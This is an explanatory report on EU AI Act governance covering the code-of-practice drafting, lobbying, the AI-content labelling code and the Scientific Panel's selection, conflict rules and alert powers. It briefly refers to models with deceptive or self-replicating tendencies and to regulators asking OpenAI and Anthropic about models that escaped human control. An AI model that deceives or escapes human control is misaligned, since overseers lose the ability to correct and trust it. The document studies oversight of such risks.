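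Campaigners got a workshop of their own after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible. In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission, in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, of again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the work neared its end. If they were right, those companies had another chance to influence the text after the public rounds had closed.

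The speed of the process made the imbalance worse. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), even some people who praised the process as inclusive thought its pace and technical difficulty kept others out. A charity with one person working on the code had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document being discussed. Reporters Without Borders left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would be weaker without them, although they knew their participation gave it some legitimacy.

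The campaigners' complaint about the hired consultants is weaker because they did not trace any change in the drafts to the consultants' links with model providers. Their objection is still only about appearances and risk.

Authors and other rightsholders had a more specific complaint about copyright. In the second draft, the chairs wanted companies to run copyright checks on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. In the third draft, companies had only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about the data. The European Writers' Council complained to Virkkunen about a rushed procedure, and its honorary president, Nina George, argued that authors could not enforce their rights without a title-by-title list of the works used in training. The chairs could not have settled that demand on their own, because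 the Commission was responsible for the public summary of training data. The final copyright chapter has five measures, one fewer than the third draft. One commits companies to respect rightsholders' opt-outs when they collect material from the web, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

The companies complained that the code went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, another lobbying document, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, described the planned rules as overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous. The technology industry blog Project DISCO complained that the drafting had gone wrong early on. The US government sided with the companies, and its mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech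 watered down AI Code of Practice*.

The Commission replies that a voluntary code cannot impose obligations and that this one only helps companies meet those already in the Act. This is legally correct, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the AI Office, whose staff will probably treat the code as the benchmark. One of the companies' better arguments was against outside evaluation. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to evaluate their models and test them against attack, but not to bring in outsiders, so the chairs had to rely on their interpretation of a recital. Yet the chairs kept outside evaluation and took discrimination off the list of systemic risks, even though the Act's definition of those risks includes fundamental rights. Pressure from the companies cannot fully explain these choices.

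## The chairs of the code on labelling AI-generated content

The AI Office again used outside chairs for its second code of practice, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. Six experts in two working groups led the drafting, compared with thirteen in four groups for the first code. The European Commission published the final text on 10 June 2026, according to its *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), and the chairs and vice-chairs presented it to the AI Board the next day.

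The code covers two duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect its origin. Deployers, who use such systems in their work, must tell the audience when they publish a deepfake. They must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Both duties began on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

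### The call and the six experts

The AI Office opened its call on 4 September 2025, alongside a public consultation. *EU AI Office Seeks Stakeholders for Code of Practice* (Werner, 2025) gives the deadline as 2 October, but the European Commission's *Participate in the drawing-up of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 9 October, so the AI Office probably extended it by a week. Candidates for the first code had less than four weeks to apply.

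The call invited AI providers, developers of marking tools, associations of deployers, campaign groups and academics. Each organisation could submit one application. Werner reported that chairs and vice-chairs had to be academics or other independent experts, and that nobody could be both a chair and an ordinary participant. The AI Office also admitted as observers international and European organisations that did not meet the criteria. Observers could attend meetings and send written comments.

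Kalina Bontcheva chaired the first working group, on marking and detection, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired the second, on labels for deepfakes and published text, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan. According to *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025), the AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, and also considered geography and gender.

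Pedreschi, a professor at the University of Pisa, was unpaid for his role. The university's *EU AI Office Names Dino Pedreschi Vice-Chair of Working Group 1* describes eight months of work and dozens of meetings, workshops and bilateral discussions. A postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student at the university helped him, though the AI Office had not appointed either of them.

The number of participants is uncertain. The European Commission counts "over 187 participants", but 187 is also the number of written submissions to the opening consultation, so someone may have confused the two. The University of Pisa counts more than 200 stakeholders. On either count, the group was far smaller than the first code's plenary of nearly 1,000.

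### The terms compared with the first code

| | General-purpose AI code | Labelling code |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 5 chairs, 8 vice-chairs | 2 chairs, 4 vice-chairs |
| Independence | No financial or other interest that could affect it; declaration of interests | Independent experts or academics; declaration of interests |
| Pay | None | None |
| Length of service | September 2024 to July 2025 (planned end: April) | November 2025 to June 2026 (planned end: early June) |
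| Company access | Separate workshops for model providers | Workshops for all participants and observers |
| Time to comment on each draft | 14, 27 and 19 days | 37 and 25 days |

The wording on independence may have become looser. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the first code's chairs wrote that the AI Office had selected them for independence "including absence of financial interests". The labelling code's chairs left that phrase out of their own account. This is weak evidence, because an introduction to a draft does not set the selection rules, and the new chairs also had to declare their interests. But a financial test was at least as important for the labelling code, because some firms sell watermarking and detection tools, and an academic with shares in one could have gained from rules that made companies buy them.

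Company access changed more clearly. Separate workshops for model providers had drawn the most complaints about the first code. For the labelling code, the European Commission planned to invite all participants and observers to the plenaries, working-group meetings and technical workshops. Participants in the first code had also complained about missing minutes. This time the Commission put the minutes of the first three meetings online with a list of participants, as its *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) shows.

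Private access may have continued. The University of Pisa mentions bilateral discussions without naming the parties, some of which may have been large AI companies. A list of meetings from each of the six experts, like the one Peukert published for the first code, would have shown whether they were.

Participants also had more time. Digital Policy Alert's *European AI Office announced drafting of Code of Practice* dates the first draft to 17 December 2025, with comments due by 23 January 2026. The second draft came out on 5 March, with responses due by 30 March, according to MLex's *GenAI developers see second iteration of EU code of practice* (2026). Both comment periods were longer than most of those for the first code, although the first again ran over Christmas. The final text appeared 53 days before the legal duties began, compared with 23 days for the first code.

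The chairs still found the schedule tight. In December they wrote that they had not had time to work out detailed proposals on every issue. They published two drafts for comment instead of three and, like their predecessors, finished the text without another round of written comments.

The AI Office also repeated the problem of publishing a code before the Commission had finished the related guidelines. The chairs had left the meaning of key definitions and exceptions to those guidelines, so a publisher could read how to label a deepfake before the Commission had decided what counted as one. The Commission promised the guidelines before 2 August.

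It is unclear whether complaints about the first code led the AI Office to make any of these changes. The European Commission's *Guidelines and Code of Practice on transparent AI systems* compares the two codes only by subject. The change to company access matches the earlier criticism so closely that a connection is likely. There may be fewer experts simply because the topic is narrower.

### How the marking rules changed

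The most technical argument was over how many marks a provider must put on its output. One method is to attach metadata, a digitally signed record in the file that identifies the content as AI-generated, but anyone can remove it. Another is a watermark, a slight change to the content itself that software can detect but people do not notice. A watermark is harder to remove but works poorly in short texts. The chairs concluded that neither method was enough alone and asked for both.

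In the first draft they asked for a good deal more. Between December and June they made much of it optional:

| Measure | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Several | At least two | Two for most content, one in specific cases |
| Watermark | All content | All but very short text, plus a second, publicly readable one for audio, images and video | All but very short text |
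| Stored copies or "fingerprints" of output | Required where other marks fall short | Optional | Optional |
| Tools to detect content that carries no mark | Required of model providers | Optional | Optional |
| Record of how the content was made and edited | Required where feasible | Optional | Optional |
| Built-in option to add a visible label | Required, and on by default | Optional | Optional |

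The chairs gave a legal reason for the largest changes. According to *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), they made voluntary the measures they had identified as going beyond the AI Act. Companies had made the same objection to the first code, with less success. In the final labelling code, the chairs specified that "will" marks measures needed to comply with the Act, while "encouraged" and "may" mark optional ones. A company can therefore see which measures it could ignore without breaking the law.

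It is much harder to tell whose comments persuaded the chairs because, unlike those of the first code, they did not note what kind of respondent had asked for each change. They thanked hundreds of participants and observers from industry, academia and civil society, and said they had also used contributions from member states and members of the European Parliament. Representatives of the working groups had presented their progress to a parliamentary group on 4 February, according to the European Parliament.

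The changes mostly helped providers, who would have had to build and run the extra tools, so provider lobbying is a plausible explanation. But member states or academics could have raised the same legal objection, and the published drafts do not show whether lobbying led to the changes.

Some later changes had a clearer technical basis. In December the chairs had asked for advice on very short texts, because marking them could make them much less useful. The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) required a watermark in plain text longer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). It accepted a watermark alone for such text, because plain text cannot carry metadata. It also accepted a single mark for physical products that are mainly instructive, generate content in a closed setting and prevent it from leaving that setting.

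Another late change could matter more. In March the chairs allowed a company to replace the two layers with another technique, possibly a single one, if it could prove that the replacement performed equally well on independently verified benchmarks. In June they asked for "recognised" methods and benchmarks instead, and allowed companies to rely on their own documented tests until those exist. National regulators can review the results, but they would need specialists who can tell when a test overstates how well a watermark works.

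The chairs also dropped a condition on third-party tools. Under the second draft, a signatory could use another firm's marking technology only if that firm had joined the code and shown the authorities that its product complied. The final code leaves the signatory responsible for the result but doesn't restrict its choice of supplier. This should help small companies, which are unlikely to build their own watermark.

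Providers did not get everything they wanted, as two layers of marking remain the rule for images, audio and video, and signatories must offer a way to detect their marks. The detection service must be free, but companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if the service is costly to run. Journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and campaign groups get free access with no limit on volume.

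### How the common label became optional

The second working group gave up more of its original plan. In the first draft, signatories would have used a common icon and sorted content into two classes, "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The second class was broad enough to include a beauty filter that changed someone's apparent age, an AI summary of an article written by a person, or noise removal that made an interview seem to take place somewhere else.

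Participants had already disputed this kind of sorting at the November workshops. According to the European Commission, which did not identify who raised the concern, they debated different degrees of AI involvement and worried that too many labels would tire the public. The chairs still put the two classes in the December draft, then dropped them in March after written comments and more meetings. They attributed their new, more general approach to stakeholder input and to research on labels by academics and companies.

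In March the chairs also let signatories choose between a common EU icon and their own label, if it met the design rules. Digital Watch's *European Commission advances AI transparency code under EU AI Act* reported that workshops on the code discussed how an EU-wide icon might work with watermarks and metadata. The final code includes a free, optional EU icon in three variants. Any equivalent label must show the letters "AI", in English unless a national language law prevents it. The first draft had allowed translations such as the German "KI".

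The result is simpler for publishers but less informative for readers. A label with only the two letters does not show whether AI generated a whole video or only altered one face in it. Signatories are encouraged to add that information, and some probably will.

The chairs planned a task force to improve the icon. In the second draft, they gave themselves and the vice-chairs places on it. In the final code, they encouraged signatories, researchers, campaign groups and national authorities to take part, but no longer mentioned themselves. The six chairs and vice-chairs could presumably still join as researchers, but the code gives them no continuing role.

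### Whether there will be more codes

As with the first code, the Commission and the AI Board still had to assess the published text. Pedreschi said that OpenAI announced its support on 11 June, that the work had inspired similar legislation elsewhere, and that he was working with lawmakers in California. If so, a vice-chair's influence can extend beyond the EU. The non-profit Partnership on AI is more cautious, arguing in *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* that a voluntary code needs parallel work on technical standards and on regulation in other countries.

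The AI Act provides for a code on general-purpose models and another on labelling, and both now exist. The next opportunity for outside chairs is therefore more likely to come from a revision than from a third code. The European Commission has promised to review the labelling code at least every two years, so its first review is due by June 2028. The review of the general-purpose code should come earlier. But the Commission has not committed to appointing chairs for either review. It says the AI Office may propose a "streamlined process" for updating the labelling code, which could mean a small panel of experts or a draft by officials.

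The Commission's plans for the labelling code after publication included guidelines, information sessions and signatures, but no new call for chairs. In June 2026 the AI Office sought outside experts for a much smaller task, a workshop on the independence and qualifications of those who test general-purpose models for their providers. The first code had left this question partly open, and the AI Office used a workshop rather than another drafting group to address it. Applications closed on 21 June, according to the European Commission.

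## How the Scientific Panel's 60 members were chosen and kept independent

The Scientific Panel advises the AI Office and national regulators on general-purpose AI models and can warn the Office about a model that may pose systemic risk. The European Commission recruited the panel's 60 members through an open call from 16 June to 14 September 2025. Applicants had 90 days, far longer than candidates to chair either code of practice had. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026, more than eight months after the call closed.

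The long wait disrupted the Commission's plans. MLex reported in mid-2025 that the AI Office expected to act on the panel's warnings during the year before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, but the panel was not in place for ten of those twelve months. According to MLex, the prospect of such action was meant to encourage companies to sign the code.

### What applicants had to show

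The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent experience. They also needed professional experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. A lawyer or an economist could therefore qualify, as could an engineer without a doctorate. But the impact requirement favours people who publish, because someone who had tested models inside a company and written only confidential reports would have found it hard to prove any impact.

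The call listed eight areas, and each applicant had to show expertise in at least one:

- evaluating what general-purpose models can do, how they tend to behave and what effects they have
- assessing risk, for example by drawing up safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough)
- reducing risk, through technical safeguards such as filters and watermarks and through company procedures such as internal audits
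- misuse and harmful deployment, including weapons, manipulation, discrimination and threats to fundamental rights
- cyber offence, meaning the use of models to find and exploit security flaws
- providers' own security, including protection against theft of a model
- risks that emerge from a model's own tendencies and abilities, such as deception or self-replication
- measuring the computing power that goes into training

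These areas are broader than the four systemic risks in the first code of practice. They include discrimination, which the code's chairs took off their list. But all eight areas concern general-purpose AI, and national regulators may also ask the panel for help with other products, such as software that screens job applicants. The panel may have few specialists in those products. Its rules allow for experts on particular industries, so a later call could recruit some.

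Each application consisted of a statement of motivation of up to two pages, a CV of about four pages and a declaration of interests. Applicants could write in any official EU language, though the panel works in English. They could also attach a statement in which a public authority in an EU country or one of three close partner countries vouched for their expertise. The AI Office itself checked publications and other public information for conflicts of interest.

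Zenner (2025) wrote in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that "hundreds" of people applied, and no more exact figure seems to be public. If at least 200 people applied for the 60 places, at most 30% were chosen.

Qualified applicants who were not appointed went onto a reserve list, which lasts as long as the panel's two-year term. When a seat becomes vacant, the Commission looks there first for a replacement and tries to preserve the mix of expertise, countries and sexes. It must publish the members' names, but not those on the reserve list.

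### National quotas and the gender rule

Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, each EU state should have at least one national on the panel and no more than three. The same applies to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU's extended single market. One seat for each of these 30 countries would fill half the panel. Their nationals must hold at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 of the 60, which leaves at most 12 for candidates from the rest of the world.

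The member list from the European Commission gives this distribution:

| Nationality | Members per country | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 3 | 21 |
| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 2 | 12 |
| The other 14 EU states | 1 | 14 |
| Iceland, Norway | 1 | 2 |
| Canada, United Kingdom, United States | 2 | 6 |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine | 1 | 5 |

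So 49 members count towards the four-fifths quota, one more than the minimum. Swiss experts do not count, because the regulation covers only members of the European Free Trade Association that are also in the EEA. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) and Zenner both describe the quota as covering the whole association, which would include Switzerland.

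According to Zenner, the quotas exist because national governments had to approve the regulation and used that power to press for guaranteed seats. He doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready for the work. He wanted the Commission to use an exception in the regulation, under which a country gets its seat only if it has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the subjects it needs.

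The Commission appears to have made little use of that exception. All 27 EU states have a member, and only Liechtenstein has none, perhaps because no qualified person applied. Outsiders cannot tell whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates, because they would have to compare the members with the people on the reserve list.

The quotas probably did less damage than Zenner feared, because they depend on nationality rather than place of work. One of Lithuania's two members, Mantas Mazeika, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026). Conversely, ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists Egyptian and Ukrainian members who work in Tübingen, Germany. A small country could fill its seat with someone who had left years ago to work at a leading laboratory. For the same reason, a full set of nationalities does not guarantee that the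 panel knows much about how regulators or companies work in each country.

The gender rule is much weaker. The Commission had to seek balance "to the extent possible" and, when two candidates were equally qualified, to prefer the one from the under-represented gender. But it is rarely obvious that, say, a cybersecurity researcher and a human rights lawyer are equally qualified, so the tie-break leaves most choices to the Commission's judgement. The Commission says it applied the preference but does not say how often this changed the result.

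### Who got a place

Most members work at universities. According to the Commission, the others work in independent research, in civil society or for organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends a chair and vice-chair by majority vote, and the Commission appoints them.

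Fourteen of the 60 members have links to the ELLIS network, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, or both. Ten belong to ELLIS. According to the University of Cambridge, three are current members of the centre, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two are former members. One person belongs to both groups. Some clustering was inevitable in such a small field, but people who have worked together may share assumptions about which risks matter, and a declaration of interests does not reveal those.

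ELLIS also described each of its ten researchers as "representing" a country. This is legally wrong, because members serve in a personal capacity, but the mistake is understandable given the quotas.

Zenner had other wishes besides fewer quotas, and he got some of them:

- He wanted specialists in advanced AI, including people from outside Europe, and complained that earlier European expert groups had contained only generalists. The Commission appointed 11 people from outside the EEA, one short of the maximum. Among them is Yoshua Bengio.
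- He thought the panel needed people who test models from outside the companies that make them. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) includes technical auditing among the members' areas of experience.
- He asked for members in their twenties and thirties, and did not want "a panel of retirees". The member list gives no ages, and the employers' announcements show only one post that sounds junior, Lorenzo Pacchiardi's assistant research professorship at Cambridge, so it is unknown whether Zenner got the younger panel he wanted.

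He had also credited much of the first code's success to its vice-chairs, who brought hands-on expertise and put in "countless hours". Two of them, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard, are on the panel, as are two of the chairs, Bengio and Matthias Samwald. None of the six people who led the labelling code is on the panel. The four from the first code know better than almost anyone what its drafters meant, which should help the AI Office apply it. They may also be slow to conclude that a measure they wrote doesn't work, though they make up only four of the panel's 60 members.

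### The independence rule

Article 10(2) of the regulation bars members, during their term of office, from being employed by or under contract with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models in a way that "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's call for candidates omitted that condition and imposed the bar from the day a candidate applied.

The clause may limit the ban to jobs and contracts with a provider that threaten a member's independence, or it may only explain the ban, since any job or contract with a provider could affect independence. The comma before "which" and the wording of the call slightly favour the second reading.

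However, an absolute bar would be absurd if taken literally, because anyone who pays for a chatbot has a contract with a provider. It could also exclude professors whose university releases an AI system, since the university may itself be a provider. The Commission must therefore be applying some limit, whichever text it follows. An absolute bar makes more sense for paid consultancy, because a consultant has a reason to keep the client happy.

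The difference between the regulation and the call could matter if a member took on a new contract after appointment. The regulation ties dismissal to its Article 10, so the member could argue that a harmless contract is not grounds for dismissal. The Commission could reply that the member had applied under the call's stricter terms.

Neither text requires a waiting period, so someone could have left an AI company on 13 September 2025 and applied the next day. Shares, a spouse's job or a company's grant to a member's university do not automatically exclude anyone either. The test for the chairs of the first code was broader but vaguer.

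The bar also covers ties to providers but not to the Commission. Alessandro Abate, who was the AI Office's lead scientific adviser by August 2026, was still on the member list in November. Euronews (2025) quoted an advertisement for what was apparently the same job, which involved leading the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI. Panel members may not seek or take instructions from anyone, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so anyone active in both roles would have to keep the two separate.

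### The declaration of interests

Interests that are not barred go into a declaration. Its questions on professional ties, except those on investments, cover non-profit and public bodies as well as businesses, if the organisation has an interest in the panel's field.

| Subject | What the applicant must declare | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation | Past five years |
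| Decisions and advice | A part in an organisation's internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with voting rights | Past five years |
| Research support | Grants, fellowships, sponsorship and non-monetary help, for the applicant or their research institution | Past five years |
| Investments | More than €10,000 in one company, or at least 5% of its votes | Current |
| Intellectual property | Patents, copyrights and other rights that the panel's work might affect | Current |
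| Public positions | Expert opinions or testimony for an organisation in official proceedings, and posts in which the applicant represented interests or defended an opinion | Past five years |
| Close family | Interests of a spouse or registered partner, children or parents that could appear to undermine independence | Not specified |

A final question asks about anything else that could appear to undermine the applicant's independence. Members must update the form whenever their circumstances change.

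The section on research support is one of the most useful because it covers money that goes to a member's laboratory rather than to the member. But the form has no column for amounts, so unless the member volunteers the figure, a reader cannot tell whether a company paid for one workshop or for half a laboratory. The investment threshold applies to each company separately, so a member with €9,000 in each of five AI companies does not have to list any of them under investments.

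Commission staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict of interest. If it does, they can refuse the appointment or restrict it. They can exclude the member from certain meetings or activities, such as drafting opinions, or from discussing or voting on particular items. The Commission also considers conflicts when it picks members for each task.

The Commission publishes members' declarations while they serve, though it asks search engines not to show them. The regulation does not require it to publish the restrictions it places on members. A reader may therefore learn that a member took money from a company but not whether the Commission imposed any restrictions in response.

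The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, rejects managing conflicts of interest. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, it quotes David Michaels, a former head of workplace safety in the US government, who said that a conflict of interest "must be eliminated". Zenner disagrees, arguing that the best people in AI often have some ties to industry through research grants, testing contracts or policy work. He considers this acceptable if enough members have no such ties and the panel as a whole is impartial.

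ICCL also cites an American official's complaint that truly neutral academics are increasingly rare. That supports its warning about industry influence, but it also suggests that a complete ban might leave few candidates. Zenner's answer has a weakness too. A small team does most of the work on any one task, so balance across the panel's 60 members helps little if that team's leader has a conflict of interest.

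### A member who works for a model evaluator

Independence is hard to judge for organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, because they depend on AI companies for much of the access they need. Several announced closer arrangements with the companies in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Six Apollo staff are to work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

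A panel member who works for an evaluator with an agreement of this kind is not an employee of the AI company. If only the evaluator signed the agreement, the member has no contract with the company either, so a literal reading of both the regulation and the call would let them serve. The Commission could still treat the evaluator's contract as the member's own, particularly if the member's job depended on it.

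The answer changes if the member personally signed an access or confidentiality agreement, which a company might well require before showing anyone its internal systems. The wording of the call would then exclude the member. Under the regulation, if the "which could affect" clause limits the bar, the Commission could decide that an unpaid confidentiality agreement does not threaten the member's independence. If the clause only explains the bar, the member would have to leave the panel.

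There are good reasons to want such a person on the panel. Few people outside the companies have seen how the most advanced models behave before release, and an evaluator's reputation depends on its willingness to report bad news. But the evaluator needs the company's consent to continue its work, and may hesitate to upset the company. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The panel's own rule on shares is less strict and requires only a declaration of holdings above the threshold.

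Confidentiality is a separate problem, because a panel member might have to advise the AI Office without mentioning relevant evidence they had seen. For example, METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Information could also leak from the panel to a member's employer, although members sign a declaration of confidentiality.

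The sensible solution is probably to keep the member out of tasks about that company but let them work on general testing methods. This is harder when an evaluator works with several of the leading companies, because the restrictions could then keep the member out of most of the panel's important cases. The AI Office has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on when an evaluator is independent enough to test a provider's model. It would be odd for the Commission to apply a looser standard to its own advisers.

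The autumn agreements came after the June appointments, so any member whose interests changed as a result has to file a new declaration. These interests already matter in practice, because after a special meeting on 9 October the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about loss-of-control incidents. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes that work but does not mention whether any member abstained from it.

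## What the Scientific Panel can do and what it did in its first six months

The Scientific Panel can advise, warn and ask for information about a company, but it cannot give a company orders. The AI Office decides what happens after the panel's advice, warnings and requests. In its first six months, the panel's only publicly known contribution to enforcement was to suggest questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped human control.

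### How a task runs

Most tasks begin with a request from the AI Office, which might want a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for a model's hacking ability, advice on whether a model poses systemic risk, or a template for companies to fill in. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the Commission then consults the panel's chair and may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the task, and two contributors. It chooses them for expertise and availability, and also considers conflicts of interest and security. Members can volunteer, and the Commission must consult them before appointing them. So three people do most of the work on a question, and the other 57 may do no more than comment on a draft.

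The regulation does not settle whether the whole panel must approve the result. It leaves most voting rules to the panel's rules of procedure. These can include a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless members object by a deadline. The panel adopts its rules of procedure by simple majority, but only on a proposal from its secretariat and with the secretariat's agreement. The AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service.

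The panel can also gather evidence at a hearing with companies, campaigners or other outsiders. If three members want one, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise it. The secretariat must publish the list of participants and the conclusions, but the regulation does not oblige anyone to attend.

National market surveillance authorities must apply to the AI Office for the panel's help. The Office checks that the request is necessary and proportionate, and considers how much capacity the panel has and whether every country can get access to experts. If it agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors as usual. The country may have to pay for the advice. Any fee is set at the rate the Commission pays, according to the text of Article 69 on ai-act-law.eu, which includes the 2026 amendments.

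The Commission can also appoint panel experts to evaluate a company's model on its behalf, which makes them part of an enforcement case. The Commission must then check whether the appointment would affect their independence in any panel task they already have and, if so, give that task to someone else.

### Pay and time

Much of the work is unpaid. The Commission pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so as the rule is written, the chair and vice-chair receive no pay for chairing. The Commission refunds members' travel costs and, where the secretariat thinks it appropriate, their subsistence costs.

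Neither the regulation nor the European Commission's call for candidates gives a daily rate. The regulation refers to Article 237 of the EU's Financial Regulation, the general basis for paying outside experts, so the rate is probably the one other EU bodies use under that article. CINEA's *Experts*, a page from the EU's climate and infrastructure agency, gives a maximum of €450 a day. The European Commission's general guidance for experts sets €450 as the normal rate for a full day and normally limits an expert's earnings to €90,000 over four calendar years, excluding travel costs and allowances. If the same terms apply to the panel, a member could do 200 paid days in four years, an average of 50 a year.

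The regulation lets members prepare alerts and other work on their own initiative but provides no fee for it. A member who spends two weeks documenting a dangerous model may therefore earn nothing, while a colleague who drafts a template at the AI Office's request gets paid. At €450 a day, the difference probably matters little to a salaried professor, but more to an independent researcher or someone whose employer expects payment for lost days. A member with a good idea would do best to persuade the Office to request the work.

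Under the call, members are expected to attend meetings systematically, prepare for them, comment on documents and answer messages from the chair and the secretariat, but no number of hours is given. The whole panel has met at least three times since June, once for both a morning and an afternoon. Including reading time, an ordinary member without a task may have spent about a week on panel work in six months.

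The chair and vice-chair have had more to do. They attended a meeting of the Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026 and joined the AI Board's discussions on 18 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The panel itself met on 23 November, so they had three meetings in eight days. Rapporteurs will also need more time once their tasks begin, but how much will depend on the question.

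### A qualified alert from start to finish

Suppose a panel member who works at a university finds that a widely used model can break into hospital networks with almost no human help. The company has never notified the Commission that the model might pose systemic risk. The member can start preparing a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, without anyone's permission.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The hospital example could qualify on both grounds. The alert must include the provider's contact details, a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

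The member then needs 31 votes. The regulation requires a majority of all 60 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. The Commission justified this threshold by citing the possible consequences for the company. The threshold is hard to meet on a panel of specialists, because most of the 31 would be voting on a subject outside their own field. But it prevents a small group with a shared view of AI risk from issuing warnings in the whole panel's name.

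The panel sends the alert through a secure online system and can later correct or withdraw it there. The AI Office must decide whether to act within two weeks of receiving a complete alert. If it asks for more information before deciding, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. For example, if the panel sent the hospital alert on 1 March, the Office would have to decide by 15 March. If the Office asked for test records on 12 March and received them on 20 March, it would have until 3 April.

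If the Office decides to act, it must first inform the AI Board. It could then demand documents from the company or commission an evaluation of the model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* mentions the Scientific Panel as one possible route for independent evaluations. Later the Office could require the company to reduce the risk or, in an extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The Commission could also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which would bring extra duties such as reporting serious incidents.

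The secretariat then consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The member who discovered the problem is not guaranteed to be one of them.

### A request for company information

The hospital alert would be more convincing if it included the company's own test results. The panel cannot demand these itself, but it can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. Only a rapporteur whom officials have appointed for a task can make that request to the AI Office, and 20 of the 60 members must authorise it.

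Panel members can start an alert without being asked, but they cannot seek the company's evidence for it unless officials appoint a rapporteur. According to the call, officials may appoint one for an alert, but they don't have to. Without one, members must rely on published research, their own tests and whatever people choose to tell them.

If officials appoint the university researcher and 20 colleagues agree to the request, the researcher must still show that a refusal would prevent the task and that the request covers no more than the task needs. Read literally, the first condition is hard to meet, because a rapporteur can often write a weaker report without the missing data. The AI Office also has to consider the company's trade secrets. Even if it finds the request justified, under the regulation it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission to issue, but does not have to.

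If the company replies, only the rapporteur and contributors can see the information, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use it solely for the stated purpose and explain how the team will keep it confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk. The other panel members, including those who authorised the request, would have to rely on their three colleagues' account of the evidence if they later vote on an alert.

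### Where the AI Office has the last word

The AI Office decides on alerts, information requests and appeals for help from national regulators, normally within two weeks. Its duty to explain itself varies:

| | Qualified alert | Company information | Help for a national regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Panel members | The task's rapporteur | The regulator |
| Votes needed on the panel | 31 of 60 | 20 of 60 | None |
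| What the AI Office decides | Whether to take measures or close the alert | Whether to prepare a request to the company | Whether the panel should help |
| Duty to give reasons for refusing | None in the regulation | Yes, to the panel | Yes, to the regulator |
| Duty to inform the AI Board | Before taking measures | Yes, in regular reports | None in the regulation |

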